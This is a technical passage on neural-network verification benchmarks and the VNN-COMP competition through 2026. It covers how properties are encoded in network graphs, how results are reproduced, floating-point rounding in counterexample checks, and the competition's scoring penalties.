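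Authors have also moved conditions on the *input* into the network. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023), in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, describe a benchmark from the Marabou team about handwritten digits distorted by shearing. Limits on individual pixels describe sheared digits poorly, so the team put a generative model in front of the classifier. This model takes the original image and a few numbers describing the distortion, and passes the altered image to the classifier. The property file fixes the original image and limits only those numbers. A proof then covers the images the generative model can produce, which may not include every sheared digit.

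### Physics inside the graph

The 2023 benchmark ml4acopf comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Its networks predict solutions to AC optimal power flow, the problem of running an electricity grid within its physical limits. The inputs are the loads on the grid, which vary around a case known to have a feasible solution. The benchmark's purpose is to find how badly the predictions can violate four kinds of constraint: the balance of power at each point of the grid, the limits on each line, the limits on each generator, and the range of allowed voltages.

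Checking a line's limit shows why this didn't fit into a property file. On an idealised line without losses, the power flow is

$$q = c\, v_1 v_2 \sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the voltages at the two ends, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their phase angles, and $c$ is a constant of the line. VNN-LIB has no sine. The authors therefore attached a second part to the network, which takes the predicted solution and calculates the size of each violation, such as $\max(0, |q| - q_{\max})$. With $c = 5$, both voltages at 1 and an angle difference of 0.2, the flow is about 0.99. If the limit is 0.9, the violation is 0.09, and the property file only has to compare this number with a tolerance.

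The predicting part consists of matrix multiplications and ReLU, which most verifiers handle. The checking part adds sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids, and many verifiers had no bounding rules for these. Only two of the seven teams, α,β-CROWN and Marabou, entered the benchmark in 2023. A team whose verifier was well suited to the trained network could still be unable to take part because the verifier didn't support operators used only to state the property.

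Cersyve, which a team from Tsinghua University and Carnegie Mellon prepared for the 2025 competition, puts even more into the file. It concerns safety certificates, which are networks that mark out a set of safe states for a controlled system such as a robot. A certificate must meet two conditions. Every state in the set must respect the system's constraints, and a system that starts in the set must stay in it. The second condition also depends on the control policy and the system's dynamics, which determine where the system goes next.

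In outline, the check takes a state $x$, asks the policy $\pi$ for an action, uses the dynamics $d$ to find the next state, and evaluates the certificate $V$ at both:

$$x \;\to\; u = \pi(x) \;\to\; x' = d(x, u) \;\to\; V(x),\; V(x').$$

The ONNX file contains everything needed for this, including the constraints, so a verifier can treat it as a single network. The property file bounds each state variable and gives one output inequality for each of the two conditions. The 2026 version has 12 networks but only three property files, which shows how little of the property is left outside the network.

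Ladner and colleagues list only fully connected layers, residual connections and ReLU for cersyve, although some of its tasks have nonlinear dynamics. This suggests that the files contain a ReLU approximation of those dynamics. If so, a proof about the file does not establish anything about the real system unless someone also bounds the approximation error.

### Two copies for monotonicity

A property that compares two runs of the same network needs a different construction. In *Characterizing Neural Network Verification for Systems with NN4SYSBENCH*, He, Wei and colleagues (2022) wanted to verify networks that estimate how many rows a database query will return. A query for records from before 2020 should never get a lower estimate than the same query for records from before 2015, because it returns all the same rows and possibly more.

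This is a monotonicity property. Lin, He and colleagues, in *NN4SysBench*, define it for a network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a chosen output $j$ as

$$\forall x, x' \in \mathcal{X}:\quad \big(\forall i:\; x_i \ge x'_i\big) \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)_j \ge f(x')_j.$$

VNN-LIB 1.0 can express a weaker version in which one of the two inputs is fixed, because whoever writes the property can run the network on that input beforehand and put the output in the file as a number. A Collins Aerospace benchmark on the remaining lifetime of aircraft parts includes local monotonicity properties of this kind. When both inputs vary, a query needs two sets of input variables and two outputs.

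He and colleagues therefore placed two copies of the trained network side by side in one file:

```
                  first half         +----------+
               +-------- q1 -------->| copy 1   |--- f(q1) ---+
               |                     +----------+             |
 joined        |                                              v
 input ----> Split                                        subtract ----> f(q1) - f(q2)
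               |                                              ^
               |  second half        +----------+             |
               +-------- q2 -------->| copy 2   |--- f(q2) ---+
                                     +----------+
```

The input is one list, twice as long as before. A Split operator sends the first half to one copy and the second half to the other, and the output is the difference between the two estimates. If `q1` is the narrower query, a positive difference is a violation.

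A toy estimator with one input shows the construction at work:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; 2x) - \max(0,\; 3x - 1.5).$$

Here $x$ is the query's cut-off year, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The property file for the two-copy network could be:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; cut-off of the narrower query
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; cut-off of the wider query
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; f(X_0) - f(X_1)

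(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.4))
(assert (>= X_1 0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (>= Y_0 0.01))
```

The answer is *sat*. With $x_0 = 0.4$ and $x_1 = 1$, the estimates are 0.8 and 0.5, so the wider query gets the lower estimate. The threshold of 0.01 keeps the case $x_0 = x_1 = 0.4$, where the difference is 0, from counting as a violation.

The file keeps the two cut-offs in order by giving them separate ranges. He and colleagues do the same, requiring one year to be before 2015 and the other after it. A file split at 2015 doesn't test 2016 against 2019, so the network could get that pair wrong and still pass. More files with other dividing years can close such gaps for whole years, but no finite number of dividing points covers every pair of real numbers. The constraint `(<= X_0 X_1)` would cover them all, but it doesn't fit the lists of boxes that many tools work with.

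Lin and colleagues also apply the two-copy construction to video streaming, where better download conditions should never lead to a lower resolution. For a network that controls how fast a computer sends data, they chain copies together to check that the computer eventually sends faster when the connection improves. Chaining increases the longest path through the graph from 6 steps to 40. An ordinary graph has a fixed number of copies, so "eventually" has to become "within a fixed number of steps".

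### What the larger networks cost and made possible

Roy and colleagues object that merging networks means verifying a different file from the ones that run in the finished product. This matters less when the change is a second copy, a skip connection or a subtraction, because the original network stays intact inside the larger one. A proof then carries over to the original, as long as someone checks that the embedded part matches the deployed file. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that even an unaltered ONNX file is a translation of the trained network, so merging adds a second step to check.

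Retraining or approximating a component is more serious. Lin and colleagues keep two versions of their benchmarks, a "vanilla" version with the networks as first proposed and a "compatible" version without the operators that verifiers don't support. They retrained the networks and warn that a violation in their version doesn't necessarily mean the original system is unsafe. As with the database index, a proof about their version doesn't apply to the original either.

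Mistakes in the property also become harder to find. The property file for the toy estimator contains only the condition that `Y_0` is at least 0.01, so a reader has to inspect the graph to learn what `Y_0` means. If the author subtracted the estimates in the wrong order, every tool would correctly solve the wrong problem, so comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake. The direction is easy to confuse. In one place, He and colleagues print the inequality backwards, requiring the estimate for years before 2015 to be at least as high as the estimate for years before 2020, right after explaining why it should be no higher.

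The two-copy construction also hides useful information from the verifier. If both copies have the same weights $W$ and biases $b$, then in any linear layer

$$(Wx + b) - (Wx' + b) = W(x - x'),$$

so a verifier can follow the difference between the two runs directly. This helps most when the two inputs are close together. For $f(x) = 2x$ with inputs between 0 and 1 that differ by at most 0.01, the outputs differ by at most 0.02. A verifier that bounds each copy separately finds only that both outputs are between 0 and 2, so for all it knows they could differ by 2.

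A verifier could check whether the network contains two identical copies. Lin and colleagues list the same number of parameters for the single and two-copy networks, about 103,000 in the smaller version, which suggests that both copies use the same stored weights. But the property file doesn't specify that the copies are identical, and a tool that converts the graph to its own format may not preserve the sharing. If it doesn't, the tool has to handle twice as many ReLU units, with up to $2^{2k}$ combinations of active and inactive units instead of $2^k$.

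The advantage was that existing tools could attempt these properties without a new language or parser. The 2026 results show how far they got:

| Benchmark | Added to the network | Tools that solved at least one instance | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | skip connection and linear layer | 11 | 9 |
| cersyve | policy, dynamics and constraints | 11 | 3 |
| NN4Sys | second copy and subtraction, in some networks | 8 | 1 |
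| ml4acopf | calculation of the physical constraints | 8 | 0 |

The NN4Sys figures combine instances that involve monotonicity with instances that don't, such as those for the database index. The two benchmarks with the simplest operators had the highest number of successful tools. This is consistent with the idea that unusual operators prevent some tools from running on a benchmark, but the networks also differ in size and difficulty.

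The constructions also encouraged tool developers to support more operators. In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team extended its branch-and-bound method from ReLU to general nonlinear functions, and named ml4acopf as an example of what this made possible. By 2026 the tool solved 68 of that benchmark's 69 instances. VNN-LIB 2.0 removes the need for a second copy by letting a query declare the same network twice. The format still has no sine or cosine, so the power-flow constraints have to stay in the network.

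## Public benchmark repositories and the rerunning of results, 2021 to 2026

Anyone can download the competition's benchmarks, including the power-flow networks from the previous section. To check the published results, a reader would also need to repeat the organisers' runs, and ideally an independent team would reach the same verdicts. The competition has made more progress in sharing its files than in having its runs repeated. The evidence for the verdicts comes mostly from agreement between tools, and much less from outsiders rerunning those tools.

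### Getting the files

The 2020 benchmarks are in a single GitHub repository, and VNN-COMP asked teams to add their files by copying it and submitting changes. Later competitions have one repository for benchmarks and another for results. The 2026 results repository contains each tool's answers as plain tables and the scripts that compute scores from them, so a reader can recompute the ranking without running a verifier. After the 2022 competition, VNN-COMP asked readers to help audit the results.

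By 2026 the collection was large, according to Ladner and colleagues:

| Track | Benchmarks | Networks | Property files | Instances | Sum of time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24 | 467 | 2,763 | 3,373 | 132.2 hours |
| Extended | 6 | 86 | 245 | 245 | 15.3 hours |
| Both | 30 | 553 | 3,008 | 3,618 | 147.5 hours |

A tool that hit every time limit would run for just over six days. Two benchmarks, LinearizeNN (15 hours) and ml4acopf (11.5 hours), exceed the six-hour cap in the competition's rules.

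The 2026 report does not describe seven of the 30 benchmarks. These are malbeware, which is about classifying malware, and all six in the extended track, which is for benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include in the main ranking. Readers have to work out from the files what the networks in these seven benchmarks do and what the properties mean.

Some existing descriptions of the benchmarks don't match the files. The safeNLP benchmark has two networks according to its own description, but one according to the organisers' count. The cersyve benchmark's own description gives two networks for each of nine control tasks, which would make 18, but the organisers count 12. Anyone can check these numbers in the public files.

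Because GitHub repositories can change or disappear, veriVITAL (2024), the Vanderbilt group behind NNV, also stored the verifier's 2024 competition version on Zenodo, an archive for research data. The copy is 3.7 GB, and each file has a checksum for checking that a download is intact.

### Instances drawn from a random seed

VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* asks benchmark authors for a way to generate instances from a random seed. A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same choices. For an image classifier, the program might look like this in outline:

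```
random.seed(seed)
for i in random.sample(range(10000), 100):
    write_property(image=i, radius=1/255)
```

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues had the teams commit to their tools' settings before the final instances became public. The teams could therefore study the networks and the type of property beforehand, but not the particular images.

A new seed replaces nearly all the instances. If each seed picks 100 of 10,000 images, two seeds have only one image in common on average. Scores then vary by luck from one year to the next. If a tool can solve 80% of all possible instances, the number it solves out of 100 has a standard deviation of

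$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} = 4,$$

and the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 5.7. The tool could gain or lose ten instances without any change to its code.

A benchmark's instances may change while its name stays the same. The aircraft maintenance benchmark from Collins Aerospace, `collins_rul_cnn_2022`, had 62 instances in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, six tools solved all of them, each with 39 *unsat* and 23 *sat*. In 2026, seven tools solved all of them, each with 45 *unsat* and 17 *sat*. Because the tools agreed within each year, the properties probably changed between years. The benchmark includes a script that draws the properties from a seed, so anyone comparing the two years has to compare the files.

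The name did change for another benchmark, which covers networks that generate images of a vehicle at a given distance. `cgan_2023` became `cgan2026`, again with 21 instances. Three tools solved the whole benchmark in 2025 and none did in 2026. The verifier nnenum went from 17 solved instances to one, a drop that could have looked like a serious fault in nnenum if the benchmark had kept its old name.

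Other benchmarks don't depend on a new seed. ACAS Xu always has the same 186 instances. The benchmark of two-level lattice networks has 240 networks, and a fixed rule selects as many as fit into the available time. In 2026, the rule selected 32 networks.

### Repeating a run

Repeating a run takes the same version of the tool, its dependencies and a way to start it on every instance. The installation scripts that the competition requires cover much of this.

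In 2025, teams could create an account on the submission website and enter a tool or a benchmark. An earlier version of the code for such a site is public, but it was built to use machines rented from Amazon. Under VNN-COMP's instructions, users create an Amazon access key, set up a security group and edit network identifiers in a script.

In 2026 the organisers published an evaluation platform that a lab can install on its own server. It runs the benchmarks in the same way as the official system, but inside a Docker container, which packages a program with the software it needs. Ladner and colleagues give cost as the main reason, since running every submission on Amazon had become expensive as the number of tools and benchmarks grew. Teams can now test their tools locally first. The platform should also make it easier to move the competition off Amazon later.

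A container fixes the software but not the processor or graphics card, so running times will differ between labs, and the outcome for a few borderline counterexamples may differ too. An installation script may also download newer packages than it did in July 2026, which can cause problems. For example, the current version of the `vnnlib` parser reads a different language than the old version did.

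The report records a commit, an identifier for one exact state of the code, for 12 of the 13 tools in 2026. The exception is α,β-CROWN, which has a separate repository for its competition version. Its team says this version is only for reproducing the results and that people should use the main version for everything else. Four other teams link to repositories named after the 2026 competition. Someone who installs the ordinary version of one of these tools may get different results.

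A recorded commit can also be doubtful. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit for NeuralSAT, but the tool found 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu in 2025 and 44 in 2026, and proved four properties on cersyve in 2025 and six in 2026. Random search or stricter checking could explain the drop in counterexamples, but the two extra proofs are harder to explain if the code, settings and benchmark files all stayed the same. The commit in the 2026 report may be left over from 2025.

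Licences are a bigger obstacle. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and MATLAB both need one. The eight highest-ranked tools of 2026 have these requirements, according to their teams:

| Place | Tool | Needed for a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Gurobi, for some benchmarks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | a CEA licence, free for academic research; the source code is closed |
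| 4 | NeuralSAT | Gurobi |
| 5 | NNV | MATLAB |
| 6 | CORA | MATLAB |
| 7 | Bright | Gurobi |
| 8 | n2v | no licence; fully open source |

The organisers' summary lists no external licence for Vibecheck or Bright, so a reader who relied on it would not know that both need one. The highest-ranked tool that anyone can install and inspect without a licence is n2v, which scored 984.5 points against the winner's 2,344. Academics can rerun PyRAT but can't read its code to find out why it gave a particular answer.

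### Whether the verdicts hold up

ACAS Xu is the best benchmark for following verdicts over time, because its instances don't change. Reluplex in 2017 and several tools in 2021 still ran out of time on some of them. In 2026, with the same time limit as in 2021, three tools solved everything:

| Tool | 2025: *unsat* | 2025: *sat* | 2026: *unsat* | 2026: *sat* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 139 | 47 |
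| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 139 | 47 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 139 | 44 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 139 | 44 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 137 | 47 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 130 | 47 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 115 | 42 |

Equal totals don't prove that the tools agree on each instance. But a tool that answered *unsat* where another had a valid counterexample would have received a penalty, and the three tools with full marks received none.

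Anyone can check the 47 *sat* verdicts by running the counterexamples. The evidence for the 139 *unsat* verdicts is that five tools all proved the same number of properties in 2026. Their methods differ considerably. For instance, PyRAT and nnenum represent sets of values differently, and NeuralSAT borrows its search from solvers for logical formulas. The same programming error is therefore unlikely to affect all five. However, they could all misinterpret the file format in the same way, or prove properties that hold in exact arithmetic but are not quite true of the floating-point network.

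Verifiers agree less on some other benchmarks. On the 200 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025, under the stricter of two ways of checking counterexamples, NNV received credit for 190 *unsat* answers and α,β-CROWN for 29 *sat* answers. These published totals add up to 219, so the two tools must have received credit for opposite answers on at least 19 instances.

All of these runs took place on the organisers' system. Nobody appears to have published a complete rerun of any year's competition. Independent comparisons of verifiers tend to use other networks and properties, so they are useful for judging the tools but don't confirm the competition's verdicts.

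The closest thing to a rerun with published numbers comes from Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen, one of the 2026 organisers. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods that make networks easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration on 10,000 robustness properties for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 (5%) timed out. This figure understates the difficulty, because the networks' accuracies imply that they misclassify about 23,300 of the unaltered images, each of which is already a counterexample. About 8% of the remaining runs timed out.

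Kaulen then chose ten properties per network for a new competition benchmark:

| Time α,β-CROWN needed | Properties chosen |
|---|---|
| up to 10 seconds | 12 |
| 10 to 100 seconds | 12 |
| 100 to 1,000 seconds | 18 |
| timed out | 18 |

The competition's time limits for this benchmark average six minutes. If the times carried over, α,β-CROWN should have solved between 24 and 42 of the 60 instances, and it solved 38. This is a reasonable check on the tool's speed but a weak check on its verdicts, because it only compares one tool's totals. Kaulen is also not fully independent of the tool, since the report names RWTH Aachen among the organisations behind α,β-CROWN.

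The outside developer alabsystems has also used the public files to test *ny*, a verifier written in Rust. *ny* did not take part in 2026 but has a command for running competition instances. The developer describes the 2025 benchmark results in the repository as "not an official rank". They were saved without the counterexamples, so checking the *sat* answers requires running the tool again.

Each of the 100 networks in the SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a logical formula, and the benchmark's author knows which 50 formulas are satisfiable. For the other 50, alabsystems reports that a proof checker has confirmed a logic solver's step-by-step refutations. These verdicts no longer depend on trusting a verifier, but someone still has to check that each network matches its formula.

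For some ordinary ReLU networks, ny can also write out its proof of an *unsat* answer. The project's example is a network that computes $|x|$ as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, with $x$ between −1 and 1. To show that the output stays below 2, it is enough to add two upper bounds:

$$\max(0, x) \le \frac{x+1}{2}, \qquad \max(0, -x) \le \frac{1-x}{2}.$$

Their sum is 1, and a separate program can confirm each bound and the addition in exact fractions without knowing how the verifier found them. A team with such a proof would not need the original tool, its licence or its hardware to check the result. However, ny turns off proof writing in competition mode so that it can solve more instances. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs for *unsat* answers as a longer-term goal.

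### Vibecheck and the risk of fitting tools to known benchmarks

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak wrote the verifier Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code. It came second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN (2,344) and ahead of PyRAT (1,813.6). The same group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh. Vibecheck combines published techniques from other verifiers, such as α-CROWN's method of optimising bounds, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new".

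The team doesn't explain in the report how they tested the tool, but public files are well suited to this kind of project. The 2025 repositories contain thousands of instances along with other tools' answers, so a coding agent can change the program, run it and immediately see whether it solves more instances or contradicts an accepted answer. I think Vibecheck is strong evidence that a newcomer no longer needs years of development to compete. It is weaker evidence that the public files alone made this possible, because the developers could also read their rivals' open-source code, and Bak has worked on verifiers and on the competition since its early years.

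The same feedback makes it easy to fit a tool to the benchmarks. Competition tools receive the benchmark's name, which ny's competition command takes just before the network and the property file. A tool can therefore use different settings for each benchmark, and the NNV team says it chooses its approach this way. A user with a new network has no such settings. Fitting makes the number of solved instances a poor guide to performance on other problems, although it doesn't make a sound verifier's verdicts wrong.

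Teams also write many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 regular track, and Bak proposed or co-proposed three. Teams don't always do well on the benchmarks they write, and CORA came eighth on its own team's benchmark.

Kaulen's new benchmark gives some indication of how Vibecheck performs on less familiar networks. Vibecheck solved 33 of the 60 instances, against 38 for α,β-CROWN and 20 for NeuralSAT in third place. The gap to the winner was larger than on most older benchmarks with comparable scores, but Vibecheck was still clearly second, so if it is fitted to the old files, the effect seems modest. This evidence is not conclusive, because it comes from a single benchmark that teams could also study before submitting their tools.

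The organisers' main defence is to choose instances late, which stops teams from preparing for particular images. This does not help with ACAS Xu, and the networks often stay the same for years. The organisers also require at least half of the teams to vote for a benchmark before it enters the regular track.

SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, gives an idea of what a user can expect without expert configuration. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 46%, while α,β-CROWN solved 94%. Part of this gap comes from better algorithms rather than tuning. The baseline's results also show that some benchmarks no longer separate the tools well. On the CORA benchmark, it solved 147 instances and the best tools solved 152.

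ReluSplitter, a benchmark from George Mason University, takes a more direct approach by rewriting networks from earlier competitions. It looks for ReLU units whose input never changes sign, which are easy for a verifier because they need no splitting, and replaces them with units that do. A simple identity shows how this can leave the function unchanged. If a unit's input $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, then $\max(0, z)$ is just $z$, and

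$$z = 2 + \max(0,\; z-2) - \max(0,\; 2-z).$$

Each of the two new units can now be either zero or positive. The function and the property stay the same, so the correct verdict does not change. A verifier that solves the original but fails on the rewritten version must therefore depend on how the file represents the network.

Kaulen and colleagues suggested that future competitions could reduce tuning and use special benchmarks to track progress between years. A year later, Ladner and colleagues still listed both as plans.

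## Deciding whether a reported counterexample is real

Two bug-free verifiers can return opposite answers for the same ONNX file and property file, usually because of rounding. Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers. ONNX Runtime, which the competition uses to check counterexamples, computes in floating-point arithmetic and rounds after almost every step. If an output is very close to the limit in the property file, the real-number result and the rounded result can fall on different sides of it.

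### Rounding near a boundary

Consider a network that adds 4,096 to its input, applies Relu and subtracts 4,096 again:

$$f(x) = \max(0,\; x + 4096) - 4096.$$

Over the real numbers, $f(x) = x$ for every $x \ge 0$. But just above 4,096, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/2048 (about 0.0005) apart, so ONNX Runtime has to round the sum to a multiple of 1/2048. The subtraction doesn't undo this error. Two property files show the effect:

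| Allowed inputs | Violation | Over the real numbers | In ONNX Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | output at least 0.10005 | *unsat* | *sat* |
| 0 to 0.3 | output at least 0.2999 | *sat* | *unsat* |

In real arithmetic, the first file's output never exceeds 0.1, but ONNX Runtime rounds 4096.0999 up, so the input 0.0999 gives about 0.1000977, which is a violation. With the second file, the input 0.29995 is a violation in real arithmetic, but ONNX Runtime returns about 0.2998047 for it and never returns more for any allowed input.

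The figure of 4,096 exaggerates the problem, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are only about 0.0000001 apart. However, a deep network has many more steps in which rounding errors can build up.

Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that such cases can be produced deliberately. Their method searches a trained network for inputs on which a complete verifier's robustness claim is false. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier return wrong results.

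A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For the first property file, doing this in 64-bit arithmetic gives an upper bound barely above 0.1. The verifier then answers *unsat*, which is correct for exact arithmetic but not for ONNX Runtime. In 32-bit arithmetic the upper bound is 0.1000977, so the verifier would have to answer *unknown*. *No Soundness in the Real World* makes the same distinction between bounding a network's exact output and bounding a deployed program's output, which also depends on the precision and order of its operations.

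Few competition teams discuss floating-point soundness in their tool descriptions. The PyRAT team claims it without restriction in the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, but only for CPU runs in the 2026 report. VNN-LIB 1.0 property files don't specify floating-point arithmetic either, since they declare every variable as a real number, although version 2.0 has numeric types.

### The checking rules up to 2025

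Under the counterexample format that followed the disputes of 2021, tools were supposed to report the network's outputs along with the inputs. In 2024 Brix and colleagues found that some tools left out the outputs and others gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's. The rules were unclear about how to handle either case. The organisers decided to ignore the reported outputs and run each input through ONNX Runtime themselves. They also published an alternative ranking that penalised missing or incorrect outputs.

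The 2025 competition again used only the inputs to check reported counterexamples. Its report also includes an alternative scoring scheme, under which NNV and nnenum swap fifth and sixth place.

Recomputing the outputs removes dependence on the tool's arithmetic, but the organisers still had to decide how closely a counterexample must satisfy the query. According to Ladner and colleagues, in editions before 2026 they accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. This was meant to allow for rounding errors, but a tolerance on the inputs changes the verification problem.

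The two-input classifier from the section on VNN-LIB 1.0 shows how a tolerance can lead to conflicting answers. Its property holds for radii below 0.35. At a radius of 0.34995, class 0 scores at least 0.2001 everywhere in the allowed region and class 1 scores 0.2, so the correct answer is *unsat*. A tolerance of 0.0001 on each input also allows the point $(0.24995, -0.05005)$, where class 0 scores only 0.1999. One verifier can therefore prove the original property while another returns a counterexample to the relaxed one. The organisers must then either penalise a correct proof or accept both answers.

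The effect can be much larger for images. If a network adds up 3,072 inputs with weights of 1 or −1, shifting each input by 0.0001 can change the sum by about 0.31, which is far more than a rounding error in a typical score.

In 2025, opposite answers both received credit on at least 19 of the CIFAR-100 instances discussed in the previous section. The published totals don't show whether the tolerance was responsible.

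### The 2026 rule

In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. They ran each submitted input through ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, with ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12, and compared the resulting outputs with the original property file. There are three possible results:

| Input | Recomputed output | Points | Can it prove an *unsat* answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the limits exactly | satisfies the query exactly | full | yes |
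| within the limits exactly | satisfies it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | full | no |
| anything else | anything else | penalty | no |

The middle row covers the second property file for the 4,096 network. The input 0.29995 gives an output about 0.000095 below the threshold, so the competition gives full points both to the tool that reports it and to a tool that answers *unsat*, without having to decide which is right.

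For the first file, the rule accepts the counterexample because the input 0.0999 satisfies the query exactly in ONNX Runtime. A verifier that correctly proved the property over the real numbers would therefore lose points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that the reference result is itself a finite-precision calculation, so their rule can be reproducible but still depend on the implementation.

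The check is also not fully reproducible. The organisers ran it on the CPU of whichever type of machine each team had chosen, so a borderline input could pass on one machine and fail on another.

The effect of a fixed output tolerance also depends on the scale of the outputs. If class 0 beats class 1 by 0.05 on some input, the gap is much larger than the tolerance. Dividing all the weights and biases in the last layer by 1,000 shrinks the gap to 0.00005 without changing any classification. The same input would then earn full points as a counterexample, although the network classifies it correctly.

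Exact input checking also requires tools to account for rounding. Many counterexamples lie at the edge of the allowed region, because attacks change inputs as much as the limits allow. The 32-bit floating-point number closest to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015, so an exact comparison with an upper limit of 0.1 would reject it. A tool can avoid this by moving its counterexample slightly inwards, as long as the output still violates the property.

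### An instance with two accepted answers

The new rule makes it possible for both answers to earn full points, and this happened in the 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control. It has 50 instances, and none of the five listed tools received a penalty:

| Tool | *unsat* | *sat* | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 | 16 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| PyRAT | 32 | 17 | 49 |
| n2v | 23 | 16 | 39 |
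| NNV | 18 | 1 | 19 |

α,β-CROWN answered every instance and returned *sat* for 16 of them. Vibecheck and PyRAT each have 17 accepted *sat* answers, so each must have received credit for at least one instance that α,β-CROWN claimed to have proved. Under the rules, an exact counterexample would have cost α,β-CROWN points. The counterexamples in question must therefore have satisfied the query only with the tolerance, unless the scoring departed from the rules.

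This doesn't mean that α,β-CROWN was right. The output may have missed the threshold only because ONNX Runtime rounded it, as with the second property file above, in which case the real-valued network does violate the property. The output may also narrowly miss the threshold without rounding.

Such conflicts seem to be rare. This comparison of totals is possible for 20 of the 30 benchmarks, because in those at least one tool solved every instance without a penalty. The totals imply a conflict only for adaptive cruise control. The comparison can miss conflicts, though, because two tools can disagree on individual instances and still have the same totals.

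### The penalties of 2026

Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track:

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP (54), malbeware (2), ACAS Xu (1), cersyve (1) |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
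| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together, so a penalty can mean either that a tool gave the wrong answer or that it gave the right answer without valid evidence.

The ACAS Xu results fit David Shriver's explanation that a last-minute bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid. All 46 of Agate's penalties on this benchmark were for instances where other tools had valid counterexamples. If Agate's counterexamples had been valid, it would have scored 1,310 points instead of −6,050.

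The bug explains less fully the 15 penalties that Agate received on the power-flow benchmark ml4acopf. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, so at least eight of Agate's penalties were for instances that α,β-CROWN had proved. If those proofs are right, those instances have no valid counterexamples.

The report gives no cause for the penalties of most of the other tools. The instance results show that ACT's three penalties on ACAS Xu were for properties that several tools proved, so ACT must have answered *sat* without a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT's eight penalties on SoundnessBench were for instances where another tool found a valid counterexample, so NeuralSAT could have either answered *unsat* incorrectly or given an invalid counterexample.

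The penalties reduced NeuralSAT's scores to zero, the minimum for a benchmark, on SoundnessBench and on safeNLP, where it had 963 correct answers. If its penalised answers had counted as *unknown*, it would have gained about 140 points in the overall score and finished third instead of fourth.

### Why *unsat* answers are harder to check

An *unsat* answer is a claim about every allowed input. The competition can show it is wrong only if another tool finds an exact counterexample, and otherwise the answer earns full points.

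This can offer little protection, as the vision transformer benchmark, ViT, shows. Its 200 instances are robustness properties for two small transformers. ACT answered *unsat* on all 200, in about 0.8 to 1.5 seconds each. α,β-CROWN had the next most answers, 123, and reached the 100-second time limit on the rest.

ACT's method may work unusually well on these networks, but its other results give reason for caution. On CIFAR-100 it proved 35 properties, against 127 for α,β-CROWN. False proofs are also hard to catch on the benchmark for these networks, because the α,β-CROWN team built it by removing images that a simple method could verify and images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. No tool reported an accepted counterexample for any of the 200 instances, so a program that printed *unsat* every time without reading the network would have earned the same score as ACT.

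All 200 properties may well be true, because the attack had already failed on them. But a verifier has to prove that a property is true, and the score doesn't show whether ACT did. The benchmark's own developers warn that it may not reveal soundness problems.

In 2024 the α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's competition version was unsound on the ViT networks. Marabou passed part of the problem to the optimisation program Gurobi, which reported that no solution existed in cases where the Marabou team expected counterexamples. The Marabou team was still looking for a fix when Brix and colleagues wrote their report.

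ViT, NN4Sys, VGGNet16 and YOLO are the only four benchmarks in the 2026 regular track with no accepted counterexamples. Together they have 484 instances, or 14% of the track. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, the α,β-CROWN team kept some instances with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound tools.

### Benchmarks with hidden or known answers

In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduce SoundnessBench, a benchmark of networks trained so that certain inputs violate the property but the usual attacks fail to find them. A verifier that searches briefly, finds nothing and then relies on a faulty proof method will answer *unsat* on an instance with a known violation. They report that the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

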